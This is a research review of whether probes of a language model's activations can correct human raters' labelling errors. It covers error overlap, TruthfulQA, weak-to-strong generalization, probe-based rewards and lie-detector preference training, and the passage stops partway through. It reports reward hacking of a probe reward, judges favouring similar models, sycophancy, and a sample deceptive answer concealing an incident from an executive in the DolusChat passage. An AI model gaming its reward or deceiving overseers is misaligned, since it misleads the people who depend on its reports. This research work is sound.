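If a user says that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and asks for a comment, the developer can remove the user's opinion from the prompt and take the readout on the claim alone. This could help with sycophancy, where the rater's error depends on the user's stated belief. It won't help with a misconception that comes from the training text, because the prompt then contains no opinion to remove.

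## Which rater errors are also in the training text?

If raters and a readout make the same mistake, comparing them won't reveal it. The value of a readout therefore depends on how many of its errors the raters also make, which its overall accuracy doesn't measure.

### Two readouts with the same accuracy

Suppose raters label 1,000 yes-or-no items and get 200 wrong, while a readout gets 150 wrong. An expert then checks every item on which the raters and the readout disagree, and always finds the right answer. When both get an item wrong, they give the same answer, so the expert never sees it. If both get the same c items wrong, they disagree on (200 − c) + (150 − c) = 350 − 2c items, and c errors remain after the review.

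| | 120 common errors | 30 common errors |
|---|---|---|
| Readout's accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| Rater errors that the readout gets right | 80 of 200 | 170 of 200 |
| Readout errors on items that raters got right | 30 | 120 |
| Disagreements for the expert to check | 110 | 290 |
| Errors left after the review | 120 | 30 |

Replacing every label with the readout's answer leaves 150 errors with either readout. If an expert instead checks the cases where the readout and the label disagree, the readout on the right leaves only a quarter as many errors as the other, though it takes more than twice as much checking. The expert finds a rater error in 59% of its disagreements, compared with 73% for the other readout, so a developer who judged readouts by this percentage would choose the one that leaves 120 errors.

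Thirty common errors is what chance would produce, since a readout that errs independently on 15% of items will err on about 15% of the raters' 200 mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, describe an existing measure of overlap beyond chance, called error consistency:

k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

"Observed" is the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong, and "expected" is what that share would be if their errors were independent. Here the expected share is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.71. With 120 common errors, the observed share is 0.89 and k is 0.62. With 30 common errors, k is 0.

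To estimate the overlap, an expert has to check some items on which the raters and the readout agree. A random sample of 100 such items would contain about 13 errors in the first case and about 4 in the second.

### Questions chosen for popular mistakes

The best-known evidence that models repeat human errors comes from *TruthfulQA*, a set of 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a misconception. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the questions to elicit "imitative falsehoods", which are false answers that are likely in the training text. A model gives such an answer because it has learned to predict that text well.

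The most truthful model tested, the largest version of GPT-3, avoided false statements on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models in the same family generally did worse. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied that you smash a mirror, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Larger models did better on questions worded the same way but without a misconception, which suggests that their extra errors came from imitating the training text rather than from a general weakness.

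But a developer can't use the test to estimate how large the overlap usually is. Lin and colleagues started from questions that some people get wrong and discarded those that GPT-3 consistently got right. That left 437 questions, and they used what they had learned to write the other 380. They were looking for shared errors and found many, but a random sample of raters' mistakes could contain far fewer.

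According to *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, later work found that truthfulness starts to rise again beyond a certain model size. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) similarly reports that reasoning and truthfulness trade off in small models but improve together above a critical scale, which it says all frontier models have passed.

Scores for individual models are harder to interpret. *Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (2025) gives 70% for an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Model Responses* (2026) uses a different marking scheme and gives 67% for both DeepSeek-v3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. DeepSeek-v3 scored 0.74 on logical falsehoods but only 0.30 on misinformation. These models are well behind the best of late 2026. *HalluLens* (2025) also points out that some of the test's reference answers are wrong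 or out of date. The questions have been public since 2021, so a newer model could score well by having memorized the answers.

### Myths that people and models believe

Researchers have also compared people and models on myths they hadn't chosen to fool a model, with mixed results. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) tested myths such as the idea that handwriting reveals personality, and people believed them more than models did. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) found the opposite for 28 statements about autism, on which people were wrong 36% of the time and models 45%.

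The autism study is more informative about whether people and models make the same errors, because it reports where each group did better. One of the myths on which people most clearly outperformed the models was that autistic people have no empathy, which only 15% of people agreed with. Models did better on claims widely debunked in the scientific literature, such as that screen use causes autism. People and models erred partly on different items.

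Almost a fifth of the participants had a close relationship with an autistic person, and the researchers suggest that such contact gives people evidence that a model can't get from text. If so, a readout could be wrong where raters with relevant experience are correct. Both studies tested models' answers, though, and a readout might be more or less accurate than the answers.

### Which authors repeat the mistake

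A model may be able to reject a popular falsehood if the sources that repeat it are recognizably unreliable. This follows from the persona hypothesis in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. No source is right about everything, but shared features such as a formal style could let a model group a health agency that is right about vaccines with a newspaper that is right about elections.

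In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Alpaca, a small chat model, on correct answers to some of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on others that shared no facts with them. Its truthfulness rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers lowered it to 10%, and training on ordinary trivia didn't help. The model seems to have switched which group of authors it imitates. But "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so part of the gain may come from a habit of saying no. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthfulness rose only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error.

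The researchers then trained small transformers on equations attributed to invented authors whose reliability they controlled. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one, so one author might write "3 op 2 = 5" and another "3 op 2 = 1". In one version, two authors used the true meanings at least 80% of the time and two others at most 20%. In another, each author was reliable about different operators.

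When one group was consistently reliable, probes could more accurately predict whether the model would answer truthfully on new operators. In a further test without such a group, the model gave false answers on behalf of the most reliable author because the most similar author in its training data was wrong about the operator being tested.

The models also represented both the true and the false answers. When there was a reliable group, probes recovered the true answer to at least 92% of equations and the false answer to at least 79%, whichever kind of author the model was imitating. A readout could therefore recover the true answer, but it could also pick up the false one instead.

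If the hypothesis is right, whether reliable authors believe a falsehood matters more than how many people believe it. A readout of what reliable authors say would correct raters who think that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. In a model trained on text from 1975, it would reinforce the belief that stress causes stomach ulcers, because that error also appeared in medical journals. The paper defines truthful text as text that agrees with most experts in a field, so an error that those experts share counts as truthful.

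### One wrong answer or many

Training can also cancel errors without identifying reliable authors, if different authors make different errors. In *Transcendence* (2024), researchers trained a model on games by chess players up to a certain level and found that it could play better than any of them. Choosing the model's most likely move works like a majority vote, so the players' errors must be uncorrelated, as *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) notes.

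For example, suppose 40% of writers give the right answer to a question. If the other 60% divide evenly among six wrong answers, each wrong answer gets only 10%, so the right answer is still the most common. But a popular misconception can lead all 60% to give the same wrong answer, which is then more common than the right one.

Krestnikov's experiments with false rules of arithmetic show this effect. When a single false rule produced all the wrong solutions, a very small model preferred the correct solution to a wrong one in 47% of comparisons. When two false rules together produced the same number of errors, the figure rose to 79%. Yet the correct solution's share of the total probability stayed at about 48%. The model preferred it more often because the wrong solutions divided the remaining probability between them, not because the model had become better at recognizing correct arithmetic.

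### Probes on errors that the text contains

Researchers often remove shared errors before they test probes. For instance, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) drops every question that the model normally gets wrong, which is sensible in a study of lying but leaves no shared errors to test.

Medical exams have a similar limitation, because their answers follow current medical teaching, as does much of the training text. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that truth probes lost only about 0.03 AUROC when applied to a new specialty and about 0.10 when the writing style changed, although their performance was less consistent on other question sets. Questions on which medical advice has changed would be more informative. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) collected some from the Cochrane Collaboration's reviews of medical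 research.

The result for outdated science is encouraging. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, a truth probe on Llama 3.3 70B did not rate falsehoods as any truer when people had once believed them. Its average score was −1.10 for falsehoods that people of an earlier era believed, −0.97 for falsehoods they would have rejected, and +0.41 for statements that were accepted then and are still true.

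When a prompt told the model to play a historical character, scores fell for every kind of statement, but they fell less for falsehoods the character would have believed (by 0.91) than for other falsehoods (by 1.88). A readout taken while the model is writing as somebody else may therefore pick up some of that person's errors.

Falsehoods planted in a model by training are closer to a shared error than old falsehoods that the model has seen corrected, and the evidence on them is less favorable to readouts. *Believe It or Not* found that truth probes tended to rate planted falsehoods as true in multiple-choice questions. The effect was weaker in chats, where the probes may have been less reliable. When a prompt warned the model that its training had included false facts, the probe's scores changed less for planted falsehoods than for falsehoods that appeared only in a prompt. This fits the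 suggestion in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) that such probes measure what a model believes, which can differ from the truth.

A better test than planting falsehoods would use a model whose training text predates the correction. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on text from 1700 to 1913. A researcher could fit a probe to claims that were as settled in 1913 as they are now, then apply it to the claim that light travels through a substance called the aether. Many physicists still accepted this claim in 1913, although experiments had failed to detect the aether. If the probe classified the claim as false, that would be strong evidence that a model can combine findings in its training text to reject a claim that many of the people who wrote that text believed.

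Such a test would face two practical problems:

- The model is weak. It answered 43% of a set of easy science questions correctly, compared with 77% for a smaller modern model, so a failure might mean only that it doesn't understand the physics.
- Later text can slip in through library stamps, editors' notes or training examples that a modern model wrote. Luo and colleagues filtered their data heavily for this reason. They report that another model, with a cutoff of 1930, could name the US president of 1936.

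That other model, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, has a modern counterpart with the same architecture and the same amount of training compute. Comparing probes on the two would help separate the effect of the training text from that of the model's ability.

### Errors common to many models

Looking for disagreement between readouts from several models is a poor way to find errors if the models all make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that, on a test of Colombian law, the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of the questions, below the best single model's 91%, even though at least one model was right on 98%.

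Models from different companies can also make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both missed, although neither company had announced a connection between them.

Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more accurate ones had more similar errors, even after allowing for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. They extended error consistency to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to include the models' probabilities. They then sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group.

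Goel and colleagues didn't establish the cause of the trend, though shared training text is an obvious explanation. Harder questions explained little of the trend. It was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, so post-training may be partly responsible.

They also found that models grade other models more leniently when the two make similar errors. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the same questions and the Llama model scored 51%. All nine judges favored similar models after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A judge that holds a misconception will approve an answer that repeats it, and a reward read from the judge's activations could easily be high for that answer too.

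In another experiment, small models labeled the training data for larger ones. The larger models gained more when their errors differed more from their labeler's. The correlation between error similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. These correlations don't establish cause, but they are consistent with the 1,000-item example, in which a second opinion helps most when its errors fall on different items.

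Errors that models share with one another may not be errors that raters make, so comparing models with people is more relevant. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compares people with 46 open models on everyday reasoning problems. People and models tended to succeed and fail on the same items, and in some cases changing a single word had a similar effect on both. This kind of shared error is harder to spot than a myth, because no sentence in the training text needs to state it.

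To measure the overlap for a particular task, a developer needs individual answers from both the raters and the model. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) uses 3,202 exam questions, which students answered correctly about 60% of the time on average. It checks whether a model that answers incorrectly picks the wrong answer students chose most often. A developer could compare a readout with raters in the same way, using items that experts have checked.

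### Sorting rater errors by likely overlap

Nobody has measured the overlap between a truth readout's errors and each kind of rater error, so any ranking relies partly on inference. The table separates measured results from guesses.

| Rater error | Likely overlap | Measured | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haste | Low | A model trained on many chess players can cancel their scattered mistakes | Hurried raters' slips rarely recur in text whose authors had more time |
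| Liking for length | Medium | Human annotators and AI judges both sometimes favor long answers | A readout of truth is less exposed than a readout of overall quality |
| Liking for flattery | Low for a claim on its own, higher if the prompt contains the user's opinion | Opinions in a prompt shift many readouts | Text contains flattery, but also many descriptions of it as insincere |
| Missing expertise | Low where specialists have published, higher where knowledge comes from experience | Models beat people on autism myths that the literature has debunked, and lost on some about everyday abilities | Other subjects follow the same pattern |
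| Popular misconceptions | Medium, and lower for those that reliable authors often correct | Models repeat many of them, though larger models seem to be improving | Readouts follow the models' answers |
| Errors of a whole period | High | Small models don't filter out most consistent false rules, and probes often rate planted falsehoods as true | Real errors that no text corrects behave the same way |

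It is least clear whether the training text also contains the errors raters make in haste. If a rater misreads a number, there is no reason to expect a readout to make the same mistake. But raters in a hurry may accept whatever sounds right, as the judges with three minutes per question seem to have done when a model gave them invented statistics. A readout that responds to familiar wording could fail on the same answers.

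A readout probably helps most when raters lack expertise. A developer can hire only a limited number of cardiologists, but the training text contains the work of thousands. The raters' ignorance is then a pool error, and the correct answer comes from the kind of author a model is most likely to treat as reliable.

Improving the labels also changes the overlap. In the case with 120 common errors, the raters make 80 mistakes that the readout avoids. Suppose more time and better instructions eliminate 60 of these, but none of the 120 that are also in the training text. The raters now get 140 items wrong and the readout still gets 150 wrong, so the labels are now more accurate. The two disagree on only 50 items, and an expert who checks all 50 will still miss the 120 common errors. A readout therefore helps less as raters become more careful, because it shares a larger fraction of their remaining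 mistakes.

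## Training on the model's own signal against training on wrong human labels

Knowing which items the raters and a readout get wrong isn't enough to tell which would train the better model. A model trained on wrong labels may not repeat every error in them, and one trained on an accurate readout may learn to raise the readout's score without giving better answers.

A direct test would train one copy of a model on labels from misled people and another on a readout of its activations, then score both on the items the people got wrong. The closest experiments change part of this design. Some replace the people with a small model, some replace the activations with output probabilities, and some fit the readout to good labels.

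### A small model in place of the raters

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI used a weak language model to supervise a stronger one. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new items, which it did passably but with errors. They then fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels. To measure how well the student could have done, they also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels.

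The labels were therefore wrong in the ways that a less capable model is wrong, and the rival signal was whatever the student already knew from pretraining. The researchers measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

(Student − Supervisor) / (Ceiling − Supervisor)

Each term is an accuracy, and the ceiling is the larger model's accuracy when trained on correct labels. In an experiment on recognizing objects in pictures, the supervisor was right 56.6% of the time, the student 64.2% and the ceiling model 74.9%. The student gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, so it recovered about 42% of the gap.

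Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, probably because, as Goel and colleagues argue, the two had learned different things. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap, but only about a quarter with the weakest supervisor. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% of the gap in some pairings with supervisors of similar size, but close to none with the smallest supervisors.

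The results were much worse on the task closest to the use of human feedback, predicting which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Students recovered roughly 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Recovery rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points when the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of the answers, without preference labels.

The "correct" labels for this task were human preferences, so a student that avoided a mistake most raters make would have lost points. The low figure therefore shows that students recovered little of the human judgment their supervisors lacked, but it doesn't show whether they could improve on that judgment.

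### Letting the student overrule its labels

Burns and colleagues got their best results on language questions by adding a "confidence loss", which lets the student partly replace a label with its own opinion. For each item, the student trains toward the target

(1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1

Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 10% chance of being true and the student gives it 80%, which rounds to 1. If α is 0.5, the target is 0.55, which pulls the student down a long way but still favors true. If α is 0.75, the value for the largest students, the target is 0.775 and the student hardly moves. α rises from zero over the first fifth of training, so the labels have most of the influence at the start.

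With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this loss raised the median share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%, and the student copied fewer of the supervisor's errors. The loss helped less, or made results worse, when supervisor and student were similar in size. The researchers also set the rounding threshold to split each batch in half, which relied on knowing that about half of the statements were true.

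This is good evidence that a model's own signal can correct bad labels. But the signal comes from the student's output, so the experiment doesn't show that activations would add anything. The loss also strengthens whatever the student already leans toward, so if the student had picked up the same misconception as its supervisor from human text, the loss would make it more confident in the mistake.

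### Errors that are easy to copy

A small model's mistakes may be unusually easy to overcome. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of them, even though training rewarded copying. Human mistakes could be harder to overcome, because pretraining teaches a language model to predict what people write. The researchers list this as one of the main ways their results could be too optimistic.

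One experiment compared sets of labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different places. Each set was made by flipping some correct labels, either at random, on the longest prompts, on the shortest prompts, or on the items where a well-trained model was most or least sure of the answer. The results varied widely among the students trained on these labels. Students trained with random errors often kept improving throughout training, while those trained with errors on the longest prompts soon learned to make the same errors.

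In another test, the researchers made the supervisor's label trivial to copy by adding to every prompt a sentence in which a speaker gave that label as an opinion and asked what the model thought. Students recovered 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with around 20% without the hint. With the confidence loss, they recovered 4.6%, down from about 80%, and results varied so much between tasks that the true figure could be zero.

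This set-up closely resembles the conditions for sycophancy, but is more extreme than real feedback because the stated opinion matched the label every time. Still, it suggests that a student's own knowledge does little to keep it from learning the raters' errors when something in the prompt predicts their labels almost perfectly.

How long the student trains also matters, because with unlimited data and training it should learn to copy the supervisor exactly. On the language questions, stopping when the student did best on correct labels would have raised the share recovered by 15 points compared with training to the end. The researchers call this cheating because their set-up assumes that nobody has correct labels, but a developer with a small set of trusted labels could do it legitimately.

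### What a probe learns from bad labels

A probe can use only what a frozen network already represents, so one might expect it to ignore the raters' mistakes. Burns and colleagues tested this on science questions. They trained weak probes on correct labels, using only some of a model's activations, and had these probes label about 13,000 new items. They then trained a strong probe on those labels using all the activations.

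The strong probe could use everything the weak probes used, so it could reproduce their errors. It mostly did, and it was hardly more accurate than the weak probes that supervised it. When the researchers substituted equally inaccurate labels whose errors were random, the strong probe was much more accurate than its labels. When they added random errors to a weak probe's labels, the strong probe removed most of them and was about as accurate as that weak probe.

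Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, explain this pattern for linear learners, which include linear probes. In the simplest case, with unlimited data and squared error as the measure,

student's error = error it would make with correct labels + the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent

The student learns the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, the supervisor's average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The only difference is whether the student can represent the larger part of the supervisor's error.

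A probe represents an error as a weighted sum of activations. Suppose raters label statements +1 or −1 according to popular belief, which is right on 95% of them. Two cases show how the probe's ability to represent the raters' errors depends on the activations.

| What the activations record | Best weights | Raters' squared error | Probe's squared error | Misconceptions the probe corrects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
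| Truth only | 0.9 on truth | 0.20 | 0.01 | All |
| Truth and popular belief | 0 on truth, 1 on belief | 0.20 | 0.20 | None |

The labels are identical in both cases, so a frozen network protects a probe only from errors that the network has no feature for. It could filter out slips that depend on how tired a rater was. It is much less likely to filter out a preference for long answers or a popular misconception, since a model can easily represent length and the misconception appears throughout its training text.

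The object-recognition result also came from a linear probe, so a probe can recover from labels whose errors follow a pattern. The network in that experiment had learned only from unlabeled pictures. It may have had few features that matched those of the older network whose mistakes it was learning from. A language model is in a worse position with human raters because it has learned from human writing.

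Fine-tuning a model on flawed labels can make it easier for a probe to recover correct answers from the model's internal representations. Burns and colleagues used correct labels to fit probes to the original student models and got 72% accuracy on average. When they first fine-tuned the students on the weak supervisor's labels and then fitted probes with correct labels, accuracy rose to 78%. Fine-tuning on correct labels throughout gave 82%. A developer might therefore train on the raters' labels first and then fit a probe with trusted labels, though fitting the probe still requires correct labels.

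### Biased supervisors in later work

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies supervisors biased by spurious correlations in their training data. For example, a model that has nearly always seen cows in pastures and camels in deserts may judge the animal partly by the background. Such a supervisor is usually right, but it makes errors when the animal appears against an unusual background.

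Their mathematical model assumes that the student separates the animal from the background better than the supervisor does. With enough labeled pictures, the student always improves on the supervisor if unusual pictures are as common in its training data as in the supervisor's. If the proportions differ, the gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference, and the student can fail to improve on the supervisor even with unlimited data.

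The equivalent for human labels would be raters who trained on ordinary cases and then judged a batch with many more or many fewer exceptions. As a remedy, Liu and colleagues retrain the student on the items it is most confident about. This helped consistently across ten pairs of image models, which again supports giving weight to the student's own signal.

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) gives a less encouraging theoretical result. If a developer's original data and the weak supervisor's labels are both biased, mixing them generally won't produce an estimate that approaches the truth as the data grow.

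Using several supervisors has a similar limit. Li and Cai show that comparing supervisors' disagreements can show how their errors differ but not the error they share. They construct two situations with the same unlabeled evidence, but the supervisor that deserves more weight in one deserves less in the other. A few correct labels can distinguish the two situations. The number needed depends on how many differences between supervisors remain unresolved, not on how many activations the student has.

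Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, got results close to those from training on correct labels by discarding most of the wrong labels. They used exam questions with known answers to train a small network to predict, from a weak model's activations, whether that model's answer was right. They then applied the network to other multiple-choice questions and kept the labels it scored highest. The table shows how a 13-billion-parameter student did on new questions after learning from a supervisor that was right 43.1% of the time.

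| Training labels | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.8% |
| Supervisor's, chosen at random | 74.7% |
| Supervisor's, where it was most confident | 75.1% |
| Supervisor's, chosen by public reward models | 78.4% |
| Supervisor's, chosen from its activations | 80.9% |
| Correct labels | 81.2% |

This is strong evidence that activations can provide useful information beyond output probabilities for finding good labels. However, the network needed correct labels on related questions, and it worked less well when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

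It also read the supervisor's activations, which nobody can do when the supervisor is a person. With human raters, a developer would have to read the student's activations instead, as in experiments that combine preference training with lie detectors.

### Labels from people and labels from the model

Wen and colleagues compared human labels with the model's own in their work on internal coherence maximization. The gap between them was widest on the blog posts, where the model's labels worked about as well as correct ones. The 48 human training labels were only 53.8% accurate, barely above chance, and worked much less well when given to the model as examples.

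The comparison is a little unfair to human feedback in general, since 48 labels with so many errors contain almost no information about the task. It also can't show whether the model's own signal avoids a mistake that people make consistently, because the researchers didn't examine whether the errors followed a pattern.

On other tasks, the researchers compared the method with labels from GPT-4o and with a CCS probe, which reads activations. The figures are accuracies in percent.

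| Source of the signal | School math | Common misconceptions | More helpful and harmless answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 78.1 | 92.0 | – |
| Crowdsourced human labels | – | – | 65.5 |
| GPT-4o's labels | 75.1 | 81.9 | 65.2 |
| Model's own labels | 77.0 | 90.9 | 68.0 |
| CCS probe | 67.0 | 63.0 | 53.0 |

On the choice between answers, the model's own labels beat the human labels by 2.5 points. The probe was 12.5 points worse than the human labels and close to guessing, even though the researchers chose its best layer and the better of its two possible directions. The successful signal came from output probabilities, so the study supports using the model's knowledge but not reading it from activations, at least with this early type of probe.

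The model's own labels also worked much better than equally accurate labels made by adding random errors to correct ones. This seems to conflict with the OpenAI finding that students recover well from random errors. One possible reason is that Wen and colleagues put the labels in a prompt, which held about 160 examples on the preference task, so random errors had less chance to average out than in training on thousands of items. Another is that learning from its own errors does the model little further damage, because it would probably have made the same mistakes anyway.

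The largest comparison was between two assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet, each trained by reinforcement learning on scores from a reward model. One reward model learned from 5,000 pairs of answers labeled by the pretrained model, and the other learned from Anthropic's production-grade human labels. The two assistants scored about the same on average, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on math and code.

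Wen and colleagues suspect that the human labels were better on math and code, where answers are easier to check. If so, the result fits the expectation that a model's own signal helps most where raters are least reliable. But a reward model based on Claude 4 Opus scored both assistants, and nobody compared the answers with an independent standard. If that reward model was trained on human preferences, it would not have scored an assistant higher for avoiding mistakes that raters habitually make.

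### A reward read from activations

Prasad and colleagues used probes as the reward in reinforcement learning, so their work comes closest to the proposal. Their system for reducing hallucination used four probes. One found the factual claims in Gemma's answers, and another estimated whether each claim was false. The other two supplied the reward, one for retractions and one for corrections. These were separate because a good retraction only has to admit the mistake, while a good correction has to replace it with something true.

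Only 10 points of the full system's 58% reduction came from training Gemma to give better first answers. Leaving the repairs in the text as Gemma continued writing contributed 35 points, seemingly by making it more careful, and the repairs themselves contributed 13. An untrained Gemma with the same monitoring and its repairs left in the text achieved a reduction of roughly 31%, so more than half of the benefit was available without using the probes as a reward for training.

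The probes contained information that was hard to get by asking Gemma directly. The researchers generated 256 repairs for each false claim and picked one. Picking by the probes' scores succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than picking by Gemma's own written ratings from 1 to 10. They didn't compare the probes with Gemma's output probabilities, which might have closed some of that gap.

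Gemma also showed no sign of having learned to game the reward by saying less, which would be the most obvious way to do it. It made 63.6 checkable claims per answer before training and 63.4 after, and its scores on standard tests hardly changed.

The probes only reduced the compute needed to apply labels from Gemini and its search engine, so these results don't show that a readout can do without good labels. If hurried people had supplied the labels instead, the theory for linear learners suggests that the probes would have learned any of those people's errors that Gemma's activations could represent.

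Gemini also graded the final results. If it consistently labels some kind of false claim as true, the probes would learn to reward that kind of claim and the evaluation would count those claims as correct. For a fair comparison with human labels, researchers would train another set of probes on ordinary raters' verdicts and have independent experts check both systems.

### Internal rewards that failed

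A probe can be very accurate and still make a bad reward. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford student project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model to combine three or four numbers into a target number, a task where a simple program can check every answer. A linear probe predicted, with an AUROC of 0.98, whether the model's answer would be right. When the probe chose one of 16 answers the model wrote to each problem, accuracy rose from 54.9% to 67.0%.

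They then used the same probe's score as the only reward. Accuracy changed little for the first 30 or so training steps. By step 100, the average probe score had risen from 0.45 to 0.99, while accuracy during training had fallen from 57% to 32%. On new problems, the accuracy of the model's first answers fell from 55% to 24%.

In a second run, which started from a less accurate model, the researchers could see that training had rewarded a style of explanation. The original model's correct answers had tended to come with tidy, step-by-step explanations, and the probe had learned to associate that style with correctness. After training, every answer used the style, whether or not the sum was right. For example, when asked to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, the model wrote out a neat solution, (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which equals 84 rather than 25.

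In this experiment, the probe was trained on correct labels, so rater error played no part in the failure. The AUROC of 0.98 measured how well the probe ranked answers the model already tended to write. Reinforcement learning searches for answers with high scores, including kinds that were not in the probe's training data. If the labels were systematically wrong, a model could exploit both the raters' mistakes and the probe's.

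*When Internal Feedback Goodharts* reports a similar gap between a simulated robot's internal score and its success. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. At each stage, the robot chose the candidate action that most strongly activated the features associated with success at the task.

The internal score rose well above that of randomly chosen actions, but the robot succeeded in one of four attempts, compared with all four when it acted normally. This is weak evidence that the features themselves caused harm, because there were only four attempts, the experiment involved no training, and choosing among the candidates at random also succeeded once in four. The result does show that optimizing a feature associated with success doesn't necessarily produce more success.

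It isn't clear why Gemma avoided the collapse that Yeung and Ramaswamy saw, because the experiments differed in several ways and nobody has varied these conditions one at a time. Gemma is a much larger model, and its reward also depended on ratings for legibility and relevance. Prasad and colleagues always read the activations of the original model, while Yeung and Ramaswamy regularly updated the model that their probe read.

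Yeung and Ramaswamy prevented the collapse by multiplying the probe's score by the result of the program that checks the answer. A wrong answer could then earn at most a tenth of the full reward, however high the probe's score. With this reward, 61.1% of first answers to new problems were correct, compared with 58.3% after training on the checking program alone, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This method needs a reliable check on every answer, which a developer with misled raters doesn't have.

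## Using model internals to find likely rater errors in preference data

A developer can use a readout to choose which human labels to recheck, rather than to set the reward, and leave the final judgment to a more careful person. A false alarm then wastes that person's time but doesn't put a wrong label into the training data. Training may still exploit weaknesses in the readout, because nobody rechecks the labels that the readout doesn't flag.

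### From a few trusted labels to a preference dataset

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a method of this kind called SOLiD, short for Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors. They assume that a developer can hire cheap raters, who tend to prefer a lie they haven't noticed, and expensive experts, who prefer the truth. The method has four steps:

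1. Experts mark a small set of answers as truthful or deceptive.
2. The developer fits a linear probe to the activations that a language model computes while processing those answers. This probe is the lie detector.
3. The detector scores all the other answers. Those above a cut-off go to an expert, and the rest go to a cheap rater.
4. The ratings determine which answer in each pair counts as better, and the developer trains a model on these preferences.

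To test the method, Cundy and Gleave built DolusChat, a set of 65,000 prompts, each with one truthful and one deceptive answer. Language models wrote the examples. In one, an assistant for an entertainment app has a log showing that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. The company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one says that everything has worked normally. An answer counts as deceptive only if it contradicts something in the prompt, so the experimenters know which answer is truthful.

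They used 5% of the examples to build the detector, 90% for preference training and 5% for the final evaluation. The detector used the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model, at the end of each answer. It separated lies from truthful answers with an AUROC of 0.993. It caught about 68% of lies with a cut-off that falsely flagged 0.1% of truthful answers, and about 91% with one that falsely flagged 1%.

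The probe detected either a conflict between the answer and the prompt or some feature of the wording that usually goes with such a conflict. It couldn't detect whether the writer meant to deceive, because other models had written the answers.

### How often the labels favor a lie

No people rated the answers. Cundy and Gleave simulated the ratings by giving each lie that the detector missed a reward of 2, each truthful answer a reward of 1, and each lie that the detector caught a reward of −1. They then picked the better answer in each pair at random, using the Bradley-Terry formula. The chance that a lie beats the truth is

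- 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 73%, if the detector misses the lie
- 1 / (1 + e²), or 12%, if the detector catches it

The 2025 paper gives 5% for a caught lie, which would be correct if the gap were three points, but it is two. The follow-up by Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, uses the same rewards and gives 12%.

If the detector catches a share t of the lies, the labels favor the lie in 0.12t + 0.73(1 − t) of all pairs.

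| Lies the detector catches | Pairs in which the label favors the lie |
|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| 60% | 36% |
| 80% | 24% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 99% | 12.5% |

The simulated experts make mistakes, so even with a perfect detector, 12% of pairs would be labeled wrongly. But the labels favor the truth overall as long as the detector catches more than about 38% of lies, so a reward model that learned only this overall preference would reward honesty even with a fairly poor detector.

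### Honest and deceptive results

Cundy and Gleave trained models on these labels in two ways. The first, direct preference optimization (DPO), adjusts the language model without a separate reward model, making the preferred answer in each stored pair more likely relative to the other. In the second, a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, the model writes several new answers to each prompt, and training favors those that a reward model scores above the group's average.

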